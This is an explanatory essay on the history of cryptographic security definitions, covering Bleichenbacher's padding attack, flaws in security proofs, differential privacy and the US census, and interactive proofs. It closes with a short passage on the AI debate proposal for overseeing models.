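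The lunchtime definition doesn't rule out bit-flipping, which Eve can do only after she has intercepted Bob's message. Rackoff and Simon (1992), in *Non-Interactive Zero-Knowledge Proof of Knowledge and Chosen Ciphertext Attack*, first presented in 1991, saw no reason to expect real attackers to stop asking for decryptions once they had intercepted a message. An adversary who could have the target ciphertext itself decrypted would always win, so their strongest version lets her have any ciphertext decrypted except that one.

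Their scheme required senders to have keys issued by a trusted centre and to sign their messages. Danny Dolev, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor independently found a more complicated scheme without these requirements. They also defined non-malleability, which means that an attacker can't produce a ciphertext whose message is meaningfully related to the target's. Cryptographers later proved that non-malleability and indistinguishability are equivalent against an adversary who can get decryptions after seeing the target.

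These early schemes were far too slow to use because their zero-knowledge proofs took so much computation. In 1998, Ronald Cramer and Victor Shoup found the first practical scheme with a proof under standard assumptions, but it relied on an assumption like decisional Diffie-Hellman, which may be stronger than the hardness of factoring.

A practical scheme based only on factoring came thirty years after Rabin's, in Hofheinz and Kiltz's *Practical Chosen Ciphertext Secure Encryption from Factoring* (2009). They started from the Blum-Goldwasser scheme, whose public key is a single modulus, and added two numbers to the public key and one to the ciphertext. The recipient uses the added number in the ciphertext to check that the sender formed the ciphertext correctly. In the proof, somebody who doesn't know the factors can choose the two added numbers in the public key in a way that lets her decrypt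 every valid ciphertext except the target. With a 1,024-bit modulus, encryption takes about 3,350 multiplications and decryption about 2,380.

### Bleichenbacher's million messages

Bleichenbacher's 1998 paper *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* showed that an attacker could carry out a chosen-ciphertext attack using only the error messages sent in response to her ciphertexts. Many people in the 1990s had regarded such attacks as a theoretical concern, because they thought no sensible company would decrypt an attacker's messages and send her the results.

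His example was SSL, the protocol that protected web connections. A browser picked a random secret, padded it according to the PKCS #1 standard, encrypted it with RSA and sent it to the server. The server decrypted the message and checked the padding, which had to begin with the bytes 0 and 2. If the padding was wrong, the server sent an alert and closed the connection. The attacker could learn whether the padding was valid by seeing whether the server sent an alert, so she didn't have to complete the connection.

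The attack relies on RSA preserving multiplication. If Eve multiplies an intercepted ciphertext by the encryption of a number s, the result decrypts to s times the original message, modulo n. If the server accepts the new ciphertext, she knows that this product lies in the narrow range of numbers that begin with the right two bytes.

In a toy version, n = 77 and the server accepts only numbers from 20 to 29. Bob's message is 26. Eve knows only that the server accepted it, so it could be any of ten numbers. She tries the multipliers 2, 3, 4 and so on, and the server accepts three of the first nine:

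| Multiplier accepted | What the server decrypts | What Bob's message could be |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27 | 25 or 26 |
| 7 | 28 | 25 or 26 |
| 10 | 29 | 26 |

Eve never sees the middle column. She finds the answer by working out which messages would have landed between 20 and 29.

For a real 1,024-bit key, Bleichenbacher estimated that the attack would take about 2²⁰ chosen ciphertexts, or roughly a million. Eve uses most of these to get her first three or so successes because, by his cautious estimate, the server accepts a random number only about once in 360,000 tries. After that she can choose multipliers that are much more likely to work. Each further success takes about 11 tries and halves the remaining range, so the rest of the attack takes only about 11,000 ciphertexts. For a few key lengths, such as 1,017 bits, the whole attack takes only about 8,000.

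The attack decrypts the recorded secret, which lets Eve read that connection, but it doesn't reveal the server's secret key. Eve can also use the server to sign a message of her choice, because signing and decrypting are the same operation in RSA.

A checksum or signature inside the message may not help. If the server sends one error for bad padding and a different one for a bad signature, Eve can still tell which check failed. Even if the errors are identical, a server that checks signatures only after the padding has passed will take longer to reject a message with a bad signature than one with bad padding.

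In a statement archived as *RSA Material on PKCS#1 Crack* (1998), RSA confirmed that SSL servers were potentially vulnerable but listed secure email (S/MIME) and the credit card protocol SET as safe. According to *New Attacks on PKCS#1 v1.5 Encryption*, a conference paper from 2000, users who wanted to keep the old padding got patches. OAEP, the padding that replaced it, has the same weak point if badly programmed. Software that reveals where decryption failed can allow an attack that needs far fewer messages than Bleichenbacher's.

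Researchers later found that the original attack also worked against XML Encryption, a standard for protecting data sent between web services, and against many commercial security devices that store keys. According to Paragon Initiative Enterprises, a software security company, Hanno Böck and colleagues used a version of the attack called ROBOT in December 2017 to sign a message with Facebook's private RSA key. The following year, TLS 1.3, the current successor to SSL, dropped RSA encryption of session secrets.

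## Reading a security proof: what it does and does not guarantee

OAEP replaced the old RSA padding in 1998 partly because it came with a security proof, but the proof had a gap that went unnoticed for about seven years. Claims that a scheme is "provably secure" therefore need careful reading, and it helps to know which parts can go wrong.

Lipton gives the general form of the theorem: an efficient attack of a permitted type on the protocol would yield an efficient way to solve a problem that researchers believe is hard. It has four parts:

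1. the protocol, including what each party checks
2. the permitted attacks, which specify what the adversary can do and what counts as success
3. the hardness assumption
4. the proof, which is usually a reduction.

### One failure of each kind

Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, collected dozens of failures and sorted them in much the same way.

Their example of a protocol failure is Bluetooth. Two devices agree on a key by sending each other points on a curve. Each point has two coordinates. Each device then displays a six-digit number, and the owner confirms that the numbers match. In 2009 Lindell published a security proof in which the six digits depended on both coordinates of each point, but in real devices they depended only on the first. In 2018 Biham and Neumann showed that an intruder could replace the second coordinates with 0 without changing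 the digits. One time in four, both devices then ended up with the key 0, which the intruder also knew.

Hugo Krawczyk's 2001 proof about TLS, the successor to SSL, allowed for too narrow a range of attacks. His model left out the padding, and two years later other researchers showed how to recover messages from the way servers rejected bad padding. Researchers published a proof for a revised protocol in 2011, and a subtler timing attack followed in 2013.

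As an example of a failed assumption, Koblitz and Menezes cite an encryption scheme based on a new problem about approximate common divisors. Its designers chose keys that were supposed to withstand about 2¹²⁸ steps of computation. Fouque and colleagues recovered such keys in a few seconds.

The proof itself was wrong for OCB2, a method of encrypting and authenticating messages with a shared key. OCB2 appeared in 2004 and became an international standard in 2009. Researchers found practical attacks on it in 2018.

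When a scheme with a security proof is broken, the reason isn't always obvious. In 2007 Boldyreva and three colleagues published a signature scheme based on a new hardness assumption, which they supported with a theorem about attackers who use only the basic operations of a mathematical group. Two years later Hwang, Lee and Yung broke the scheme by solving a few equations. Lipton wrote that the attack had exploited the structure of the particular group, which the theorem didn't allow for. One of the scheme's authors replied under his post that the attack used only the basic operations, and that the theorem had failed to rule it out because its proof contained a mistake. Yung agreed, and Boldyreva and her colleagues have since corrected the assumption, the scheme and the proof.

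### A formula that every function satisfies

A definition of security can also be so weak that it excludes nothing. In the summer of 1976, Lipton heard Gerry Popek describe a large project to prove that the core of an operating system was secure. Popek wrote down a formula from set theory and said that the system could not leak information if a certain function f satisfied it. The function was thousands of lines of code, and he hoped to have the proof in two years.

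Lipton asked Popek whether he would like a proof that day. Popek was puzzled, since Lipton hadn't seen the code. Lipton then wrote a short proof that every function satisfies the formula. The project could have spent two years proving something equally true of a system that let everyone read everything. Popek wasn't embarrassed, and said they would have to find another formula.

A quick check for this problem is to try the definition on an obviously insecure system. *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (Goldreich, 2006) describes a definition of secure encryption that fails this check because it only requires the secret key to be hard to find. A scheme that ignores the key and sends every message unencrypted satisfies it. Semantic security passes the check because textbook RSA doesn't meet it.

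### The gap in OAEP's proof

Bellare and Rogaway designed OAEP in 1994 to work with trapdoor functions in general, not only RSA. It uses two public hash functions, G and H, whose outputs look random. In a toy version, Bob sends the message 10 like this:

1. He adds a check bit, 0, to get 100, and picks random bits r = 01.
2. He computes G(01), say 110, and flips the bits of 100 wherever 110 has a 1. This gives s = 010.
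3. He computes H(010), say 11, and uses it to flip the bits of r in the same way. This gives t = 10.
4. He applies the trapdoor function to s and t together.

Alice inverts the function, then uses H(s) to recover r from t and G(r) to recover 100 from s. If the check bit isn't 0, she rejects the ciphertext. Real versions have many check bits.

The proof treats G and H as tables of truly random values that anyone can look up, an idealization called the random oracle model. If Eve makes a ciphertext without looking up G(r), the check bits will almost certainly be wrong and Alice will reject it. If Eve did look it up, she could have worked out the message herself. Either way, it seems, Alice's decryptions can't help Eve.

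In *OAEP Reconsidered* (2001), Shoup pointed out that this argument overlooks Bob's lookups. Eve can try to reuse the r in his ciphertext. Suppose H(000) = 01, and Eve changes s from 010 to 000 and t from 10 to 00. Alice gets the same r, 01, and then the padded message 110. The check bit is still 0, so she decrypts the ciphertext as 11. Eve flipped the second bit, so she now knows that Bob sent 10, although she never looked up G(01).

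To do this, Eve has to be able to read s and flip bits of t inside the ciphertext. A trapdoor function might allow both and still be hard to invert. Shoup proved that such functions exist in an artificial setting where every program can consult an extra oracle, though he couldn't show that they exist without the oracle. His proof rules out any proof of OAEP's security against chosen-ciphertext attacks that, like the original argument, treats the trapdoor function as a black box.

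None of this was an attack on RSA with OAEP. Shoup proved RSA-OAEP secure for the exponent 3, using a method that Coppersmith had presented as a reason to avoid that exponent. Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues, in *RSA–OAEP is Secure under the RSA Assumption*, then proved it secure for every exponent. They assumed that nobody can recover even the s part from the ciphertext. This assumption is stronger than the original one for trapdoor functions in general, but equivalent to it for RSA. The standard was therefore sound in the random oracle model, though Shoup described this as essentially an accident.

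### Loose reductions

A correct proof can still guarantee very little. The proof for the Goldwasser-Micali scheme runs the attacker's program about 14 billion times to turn a 1% gap on 128-bit messages into a way to recognise squares. If recognising squares takes 2⁸⁰ steps at a given key length, the proof rules out only attacking programs that take fewer than about 2⁴⁶ steps, and an ordinary computer can do that many in a day.

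Koblitz and Menezes measure this loss with the tightness gap. If an attack takes time T and succeeds with probability ε, and the reduction turns it into a solution that takes time T′ and succeeds with probability ε′, the gap is T′ε/(Tε′). With a gap of 2⁴⁰, the theorem guarantees only that the attack is at least 2⁻⁴⁰ times as hard as the problem.

Their most striking example is the Blum-Blum-Shub generator, the repeated squaring that produces the pad in Blum and Goldwasser's scheme. An asymptotic theorem shows that one can safely take a number of bits proportional to log log n from each squaring, where n is the modulus. For a 768-bit modulus, log₂ log₂ n is about 9.6, and people took the theorem to mean that 9 bits per squaring were safe.

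Koblitz and Menezes put these figures into the two best explicit bounds available, and neither excluded any adversary. *Concrete Security of the Blum-Blum-Shub Pseudorandom Generator* (Sidorenko and Schoenmakers, 2005) guaranteed security against adversaries whose running time was below a huge negative number. The result can be negative because the bound subtracts the reduction's own work. The other bound, from the work of Alexi, Chor, Goldreich and Schnorr, limited the adversary's running time to 2 to a large negative power, which is much less than one step.

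The asymptotic theorem is still true, but it leaves the constant factor in "proportional to" unspecified and applies only when n is large enough. The calculation isn't an attack on the generator, and taking 9 bits per squaring may be safe, but the theorem gives no reason to think so. This also weakens the case for Blum and Goldwasser's scheme, whose speed depends on taking about 10 bits from each squaring.

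### Concrete security

To address this problem, Bellare and Rogaway popularized an approach now called concrete security. The theorem gives explicit numbers in place of "efficient" and "negligible", so a user can put in a key length and see what the theorem guarantees for it.

In the proof that Fujisaki and colleagues gave for OAEP, if the adversary looks up the hash functions G and H q times each, the reduction may have to apply the trapdoor function about q² times. With 2⁶⁰ lookups of each, that is 2¹²⁰ applications. By the usual formula for the number field sieve, factoring a 2,048-bit modulus takes only about 2¹¹⁷ steps. An attack on this scale would therefore give only a way to invert RSA that is slower than factoring, which is consistent with RSA being hard to invert. Fujisaki and colleagues acknowledged that their reduction wasn't tight, and Shoup judged that it gave a less meaningful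 guarantee than his own reduction for a variant called OAEP+. He wrote that even his own reduction was too loose to mean much for 1,024-bit RSA.

A loose reduction doesn't imply that an attack exists, but sometimes there is one. The designers of MQDSS, a signature scheme submitted to NIST, had an asymptotic security proof and chose the key sizes based on the best known attacks on the underlying problem, aiming for a security level of 2¹²⁸ operations. In 2019 Kales and Zaverucha found a way to forge signatures in 2⁹⁵ operations, which didn't contradict the proof.

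Concrete figures can also be wrong. In 2006 Bellare published a security proof for NMAC, a close relative of the widely used authentication code HMAC. He calculated that NMAC with the hash function SHA-1 was secure for up to 2⁶⁰ queries. But his reduction had a built-in pair of messages that exists mathematically and that nobody could feasibly find. The hardness assumption therefore also had to hold against attackers with this kind of built-in help, like the circuits with built-in tables of factors. Koblitz and Menezes redid the calculation with such attackers and found that the proof guaranteed security for at most 2³⁰ queries.

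### The argument over "provable security"

Koblitz and Menezes began their criticism in 2004 with *Another look at "provable security"*, which argued that the theorem-proof style of mathematics often has limited relevance to cryptography and leads to misleading papers. Koblitz's *The uneasy relationship between mathematics and cryptography* (2007) brought the dispute to a general mathematical audience and drew a series of angry replies.

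Barak (2007), in *Letter to the Editor of the Notices of the AMS*, wrote that any security theorem raises three questions: what exactly it states, whether there is reason to believe its assumption, and whether the proof is correct. He conceded that cryptographers had sometimes modelled attacks badly and that their field might have more incorrect proofs than others, but he thought that precise definitions and proofs were the only systematic way to improve. Trevisan (2007), in *The Swift-Boating of Modern Cryptography*, added that people can test an optimization program on real problems, but nobody can test a cipher against attacks that haven't been invented. Jonathan Katz, commenting on Lipton's post, said that cryptographers already knew the limits of proofs and regarded them as an essential first step.

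The two sides agree on several points. Koblitz and Menezes say they object only to the hype, not to proofs, and they want cryptographers to drop the term "provable security". Goldreich dislikes the term too, because he thinks a scientist shouldn't claim that something is secure without being able to establish it. He also agrees that stating explicit resource bounds is more accurate than referring to polynomial time.

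Koblitz and Menezes disagree with Goldreich about what to rely on when there is no proof. Koblitz and Menezes are comfortable with the random oracle model, because in more than two decades the only schemes known to be secure in the model but insecure with every real hash function have been contrived. Goldreich would prefer to abolish the model. He warned that an attack that looks contrived today may turn out to be practical, as chosen-ciphertext attacks did.

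When Krawczyk redesigned a key agreement protocol called MQV, he removed a check on public keys that his proof didn't seem to need. Menezes then found mistakes in the proof, and some versions of the new protocol were open to the attack that the check had prevented. Koblitz and Menezes cite this case to show the danger of trusting a proof over an engineer's safety margin, while Barak cites it as an example of definitions and proofs leading step by step to better protocols.

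The catalogue of failures is good evidence that a proof alone is not enough reason to accept a scheme. It is weaker evidence against the usefulness of proofs, since it includes no comparison with schemes that never had one. Goldreich asserted, without giving a count, that schemes based on intuition had failed far more often. The 1979 card deal, Merkle and Hellman's cipher and the PKCS #1 padding support his claim.

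### What machine checking fixes

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof. Koblitz and Menezes doubted in 2019 that such tools would save cryptographers much work. Their objection is much weaker since AI systems became good at writing long machine-checked proofs in 2025 and 2026. A checker would have rejected the proof that OAEP was secure for every trapdoor function, because the missing step can't be filled in.

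A checker doesn't fix the other failures. It would have accepted a correct proof about a version of Bluetooth that nobody used. It can't check whether the list of permitted attacks is complete or whether the assumption is true, and it would have certified Popek's formula. It can confirm that a concrete bound follows from the proof, but that doesn't make the bound tighter.

Researchers had analysed TLS 1.3's option for devices that already share a key, both by hand and with automated tools, and one group had produced a machine-checked proof. In March 2019 Drucker and Gueron still found an attack, in which an intruder misleads a client about whom it is talking to by reflecting messages back. They warned that automated proofs can be incorrect or incomplete if the model leaves out an assumption.

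Verifying the program itself narrows the gap between the protocol on paper and the one in use. Bhargavan and colleagues did this for TLS 1.2, with about 5,000 lines of machine-verified code. Their proof covered many details that proofs written by hand usually omit, but it didn't account for timing attacks.

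## Reusing the definition for database privacy

In 1977, five years before Goldwasser and Micali's conference paper, the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius set a goal for statistical databases. These are collections of personal records, such as census forms or hospital files, from which the owner publishes totals and averages. Dalenius wanted access to the database to reveal nothing about an individual that people couldn't learn without access. Semantic security is the same requirement, with a message in place of the individual and a ciphertext in place of the database. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017) note in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* that Dalenius considered it unfeasible in practice to eliminate such disclosure.

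Dwork's *Differential Privacy* (2006) stated the goal in the style of Goldwasser and Micali and proved that no useful database can meet it. Dwork had worked out the proof with Moni Naor.

### Terry Gross's height

Suppose a person's exact height is a secret, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. An adversary has heard that Terry Gross, an American radio host, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. She learns little about Gross's height from that alone. But if she looks up the average in the database and it is, say, 66 inches, she knows that Gross is 64 inches tall.

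The owner published only the kind of average that the database exists to provide. Removing Gross's record wouldn't help, because she doesn't have to be in the database.

The outside information causes the problem. Ken Regan observed in *Cynthia Dwork and a Brilliant Idea* (2015) that Dalenius's goal might be achievable if nobody knew anything except the database's answers.

### The proof

The general proof compares an adversary with a simulator, as the definition of semantic security does. Both get a hint from somebody who knows the whole database, but only the adversary gets the published answers. Each then tries to state a secret about someone. The proof shows that for any useful database, some hint lets the adversary succeed almost always while the simulator almost never does.

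The hint uses the published answers as a one-time pad. Suppose the database's answers to four yes-or-no questions about the population are 1011, and the secret about Gross is 0110. The hint is the secret with a bit flipped wherever the answers have a 1, which gives 1101. If all sixteen sets of answers are equally likely, the simulator learns nothing from 1101. The adversary looks up the answers, flips the same bits of the hint and gets 0110.

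Real answers aren't evenly random, and a careful owner may publish them with errors. Dwork and Naor (2010) dealt with both problems in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*. A function called an extractor turns answers that are hard to predict into a nearly random pad. Dwork and Naor required the answers to have a little more than three times as many unpredictable bits as the secret has. A "fuzzy" extractor adds error-correcting information, so two people who see slightly different versions of the answers still get the same pad.

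Limiting the adversary's computing power doesn't help here, although it made public-key encryption possible. If secrets are easy to find in the raw data, the hint takes little computation to make or use.

One possible objection is that nobody publishes hints like 1101, and Dwork and Naor concede that their adversary is arguably contrived. They also warn against concluding that privacy research is pointless. I think the height example answers most of the objection, since people do pass on remarks that compare someone with an average. The proof also shows that adding errors to the answers can't solve the problem without making the answers useless.

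### Why encryption escapes

A ciphertext can be useful only to the reader who holds the key. A statistical database has no key to separate researchers from adversaries. The researcher who looks up an average may also be the adversary, so the adversary learns whatever the owner tells the researcher.

For encryption, the simulator can replace the real ciphertext with an encryption of zeros, and no efficient eavesdropper will notice. To do the same for a database, it would have to make up the published answers without seeing the data, and if it could predict them, the database would be unnecessary.

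### Differential privacy

Dalenius had compared two worlds, one with access to the database and one without. Dwork and Frank McSherry instead compared a world in which the database includes your record with one in which it doesn't.

Let K be the randomised procedure that turns a database into published output. K gives ε-differential privacy if, for all databases D₁ and D₂ that differ in at most one person's record, and every set S of possible outputs,

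Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S].

The two databases can swap places, so the bound holds in both directions. If ε is 0.1, then e^ε is about 1.105. Suppose an insurer consults the database before deciding whether to cover Gross, and would refuse her 10% of the time if her record were missing. With her record included, it would refuse her at most about 11% of the time.

The definition guarantees only that her own record will make little difference. It doesn't protect her height, which someone who has heard the remark about Lithuanian women will still work out whether or not she took part.

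Differential privacy limits what even an adversary with unlimited computing power can learn from one record. Unlike semantic security, it doesn't rely on hardness assumptions or consider only efficient adversaries.

### Randomized response

A survey method that Stanley Warner introduced in 1965 turns out to satisfy the definition. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many people have cheated on their taxes. In the version with two fair coins, each person does the following in private:

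1. Toss a coin. If it lands heads, answer truthfully.
2. If it lands tails, toss again. Answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is.

Someone who has cheated answers "yes" with probability ½ + ¼ = ¾. Someone who hasn't cheated answers "yes" only when the coins come up tails and then heads, with probability ¼. The ratio of the larger probability to the smaller is 3, as it is for the answer "no". The two databases differ in one person's true answer, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

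Anyone who answers "yes" can say the coins determined the answer. If the researcher initially put the chance that a person had cheated at 10%, a "yes" raises it to 25%. The odds go from 1:9 to 3:9, and no answer can change the odds by more than a factor of 3.

The researcher can still estimate how many people have cheated. If 300 out of 1,000 people have cheated, about 225 of them will say "yes", and so will about 175 of the other 700. That makes 400, or 40%. Subtracting the 25% who say "yes" because of the coins and doubling the rest gives 30%.

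As encryption, this would be hopeless. An adversary in the indistinguishability game would win 75% of the time.

### Adding noise and adding up losses

Randomized response protects people even from the researcher, but it costs a lot of accuracy. In the example, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 27 people. If people trust somebody to hold the true answers, that person can count the cheats exactly and add random noise to the total. One record changes a count by at most 1, so noise with an average size of 1/ε is enough, provided it follows a symmetric exponential distribution. For ε = ln 3, the standard deviation is only 1.3 people. (Dwork's paper prints the ratio for the noise upside down at one point, but her theorem has it the right way round.)

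If changing one record can change the answer by more than 1, the noise has to grow in proportion. A table that sorts people into many cells doesn't need more noise per cell, since adding a person changes only one cell. Dwork credits Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith with noticing this. It is important for a census, which consists largely of such tables.

The losses also add up. Suppose someone answers the tax question twice, flipping new coins each time. A cheat says "yes" both times with probability 9/16 and an honest taxpayer with probability 1/16, so the ratio is 9 and ε has doubled. After ten rounds the ratio could be 3¹⁰, or 59,049. In general, two releases with losses ε₁ and ε₂ have a combined loss of at most ε₁ + ε₂. An owner can therefore set a limit on the total loss in advance, called a privacy budget, and stop releasing answers when it runs out.

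Methods that only make the data less detailed have no comparable rule. In *An American privacy emergency* (2026), Dwork and six colleagues give an example with two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. To protect the four firms, a statistics agency publishes only combined numbers of employees. With some made-up figures, these might be:

| Published total | Employees |
|---|---|
| Both firms in North Bend | 17 |
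| Both firms in South Bend | 29 |
| Both breweries | 32 |
| The two publicly owned firms (North Bend's brewery, South Bend's bottler) | 21 |

Adding the last two totals and subtracting South Bend's gives 32 + 21 − 29 = 24, which is twice the number of employees at North Bend's brewery. The brewery therefore has 12 employees, and the other three firms have 5, 20 and 9. The four totals together reveal every firm's figure, although no single total does. If noise were added to the totals, a reader could no longer solve for the exact figures.

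### Relatives

Researchers have disagreed about whether differential privacy implicitly assumes that people's records are unrelated. Tschantz and colleagues give the example of Ada and her son Byron, who are both considering joining a survey about a genetic disease. If Ada has the disease, Byron is more likely to have it, so the results may contain two records' worth of information about her. The limit on how much her disease status can change the results is then 2ε instead of ε.

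Several papers concluded that differential privacy's guarantee holds only if the records are independent, or if the adversary already knows every record but one. Others denied that it needs any such assumption. Tschantz and colleagues argue that the two sides meant different guarantees. Differential privacy limits the effect of changing the record that Ada submits, without any assumption about the data or the adversary. It limits how much the results are correlated with facts about Ada only if such an assumption holds.

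This seems right to me, but it won't reassure Ada much. She probably cares more about whether people find out she has the disease than about which record revealed it.

### Choosing ε for the 2020 census

The definition leaves ε open, and the choice is a trade between privacy and accuracy. For a single count it looks like this:

| ε | Most that one record can multiply a probability | Average error in the count |
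|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 10 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 1 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 0.1 |

An error of 10 hardly matters in a city of 100,000 but ruins the figures for a street with 20 residents.

The US Census Bureau began using differential privacy for maps of commuting patterns in 2008 and adopted it for the 2020 census under its chief scientist, John Abowd. According to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), officials said that faster computers and commercial data sets had made it easier to identify people in supposedly anonymous statistics. The bureau added noise to the detailed figures used for drawing voting districts, but not to the state totals that determine seats in Congress.

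Early tests alarmed many data users, and Alabama sued to stop the plan, though the case was later dropped. After complaints about accuracy, the bureau raised the total ε for the redistricting data from 12.2 in a test version to 19.61 in the final one. A bound of 19.61 lets one record multiply a probability by about 330 million, so the formula by itself gives residents little reassurance. But the bound describes a worst case, and the bureau spread the total over many tables and levels of geography, so the privacy loss from any one of them was much smaller.

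Some of the published figures also look odd. A commenter on Dwork's 2026 post pointed to Kiryas Joel, a Hasidic Jewish village in New York, where the census reported 17 Native Americans. He couldn't tell whether this was noise, a mistake or the truth. Scott Aaronson, who hosted the post, conceded that noise can produce absurd results, such as a few dozen people living on Liberty Island, and that researchers should have explained this better.

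### The 2026 ban

On June 4, 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned "noise infusion" from everything the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. Under the order, the agencies should preferably coarsen figures, by rounding or grouping them, and may withhold figures as a last resort. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that noise had raised concerns about accuracy and trust. The ban also covers synthetic data and swapping, which means exchanging records between places. The Census Bureau used swapping in every census from 1990 to 2010.

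Dwork and her co-signers, including Abowd, call the order political. They quote a group that campaigned against differential privacy because it makes individuals' citizenship status impossible to work out. A Commerce spokesperson told NPR that indiscriminate use of noise had undermined confidence in the department's statistics, but didn't respond when asked for examples.

The complaint about accuracy is reasonable, but the order addresses it poorly. Abowd expects coarsening to remove so much detail that most political mapmakers would find the 2030 redistricting data unusable. The order also lists permitted methods without setting a test that published tables must pass, and the brewery example shows why a list of methods isn't enough.

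The Association of Public Data Users, in *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026), reported that the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large yearly survey, had been delayed indefinitely. The bureau plans to release trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027. A new administration could revoke the order before the count. Data the bureau has already published are unaffected.

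### What carried over from encryption

Dwork and her colleagues applied Goldwasser and Micali's approach to databases, although the original definition didn't carry over. They asked what an adversary could learn in one world but not in another, and they allowed the adversary any outside knowledge. They called an early version of their own definition ε-indistinguishability.

The link between the two definitions also carried over. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (2008) defines "semantic privacy", named after semantic security. The definition compares what an adversary believes after seeing the output with what she would have believed if your record hadn't been used. Differential privacy keeps the difference below e^ε − 1, whatever she knew beforehand. For ε = 0.1, this is about 0.105 on a scale from 0 to 1. Above ε = 0.69, as in the tax survey, the bound exceeds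 1 and guarantees nothing.

Database privacy could not keep the requirement that an adversary's advantage be negligible, and the hybrid argument shows why. We can turn one database of a million people into another with no one in common by replacing one record at a time. Each replacement multiplies the probability of any output by at most e^ε, so the whole change multiplies it by at most e^(1,000,000ε). If ε were one in a billion, that bound would be about 1.001, and the published statistics would look almost the same whoever was in the database. Cryptographers want this property for ciphertexts, and they can get closer to it by using a longer key. Useful statistics require a larger ε, and somebody has to decide how large.

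## Interactive proofs and AI debate

The simulator from the definition of semantic security had another use long before Dwork applied it to databases. In Goldwasser and Micali's poker game, each player publishes an encrypted deck, and a cheat could leave out an ace or put one in twice. The other player wants proof that all 52 cards are there, but decrypting the deck to prove it would ruin the game. In Rosen's interview, Goldwasser said that she and Micali found a way to prove such facts without giving anything else away, by proving that certain numbers are squares or non-squares. To define "without giving anything else away", they went back to simulation.

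Charles Rackoff joined them, and the three published the result in 1985 as *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*. By Goldwasser's account, conferences had rejected it six or seven times.

### Proving that a number is a square

An interactive proof is an exchange between a prover, who may have unlimited computing power and whom nobody has to trust, and a verifier, who can toss coins but must finish in polynomial time. It has to meet two conditions:

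- Completeness: if the statement is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier, at least with high probability.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, no prover can convince the verifier, whatever strategy she uses, except with small probability.

Suppose Alice wants to convince Bob that 23 is a square modulo 77, which in the Goldwasser-Micali scheme means that it encrypts a 0. She knows that 10² leaves remainder 23, but she doesn't want to reveal the 10. They do this:

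1. Alice picks a random number r and sends its square. If r = 2, she sends 4.
2. Bob tosses a coin.
3. If it lands heads, Alice reveals r, and Bob checks that 2² = 4. If it lands tails, she reveals 10r = 20, and Bob checks that 20² equals 4 × 23 modulo 77. Both leave remainder 15.

If 23 were a non-square, Alice couldn't be ready for both outcomes, because anyone who has a root of 4 and a root of 4 × 23 can divide the second by the first and get a root of 23. A cheating Alice therefore fails each round at least half the time, and her chance of passing 20 rounds is at most about one in a million.

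To see what Bob learns, suppose a program tries to fake a record of the conversation without being given the 10. It first chooses heads or tails. For heads, it picks r and squares it, as Alice does. For tails, it picks the final answer, say 20, squares it to get 15, and divides by 23 to get 4, which it records as Alice's opening message. The fake records look exactly like real ones. If Bob cheats by choosing heads or tails according to some rule instead of tossing a coin, the program guesses his choice and starts again whenever it guesses wrong, so it needs two attempts on average.

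Bob could have run this program himself, so he learned only that 23 is a square. A proof with this property is called zero-knowledge. Bob also can't use his record of the conversation to convince anyone else, because he might have faked it. He was convinced only because Alice had to send the 4 before she knew how the coin would land.

### What a weak verifier can check

László Babai presented a similar kind of proof at the same conference, with a verifier who only tosses coins and shows them to the prover. He was interested in how hard certain problems about groups are. His work and Goldwasser's raised the question of which problems a polynomial-time verifier can check by talking to a prover.

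A few years later, Adi Shamir proved that the answer is IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs, and PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves. The verifier could never search all possible games, but it can check a prover's answer.

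The proof turns logic into arithmetic. Take the formula "x or y", where x and y are each 0 or 1. The polynomial x + y − xy equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. Suppose the prover claims that three of the four combinations make the formula true, so that the four values add up to 3. The verifier can check this without computing all four:

1. The prover adds the polynomial's values for y = 0 and y = 1, leaving x as a variable, and sends the result, x + 1. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 1 and 2, add up to 3.
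2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 5, which makes x + 1 equal to 6. The prover puts 5 into the original polynomial and sends 5 − 4y. The verifier checks that its values at y = 0 and y = 1, which are 5 and 1, add up to 6.
3. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 7, and computes 5 + 7 − 35 = −23. This matches 5 − 4 × 7.

A prover who claimed a total of 4 would have to send a false line in step 1. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so a random x almost always leaves her with another false claim to defend. This continues until the verifier computes the last value himself. A formula with 200 variables has 2²⁰⁰ combinations, but the check takes only 200 rounds. The real protocol works modulo a large prime. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found this method for counting problems, and Shamir extended it to all of PSPACE.

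### Two models and a judge

Developers train AI models partly on people's judgements of the models' answers. This stops working when the answers are too hard for people to judge. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed treating the person as a weak verifier.

The arithmetic method doesn't work with a person as the verifier, because it requires the value of the formula at points like x = 5 and y = 7. A lawyer can judge whether a contract clause is fair, but she can't evaluate the clause at x = 5. The problem extends beyond this method. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that can consult a black box, and human judgement is a black box in this sense.

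Irving and colleagues solved this by adding a second prover. Two models each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. In training, one model's gain is the other's loss.

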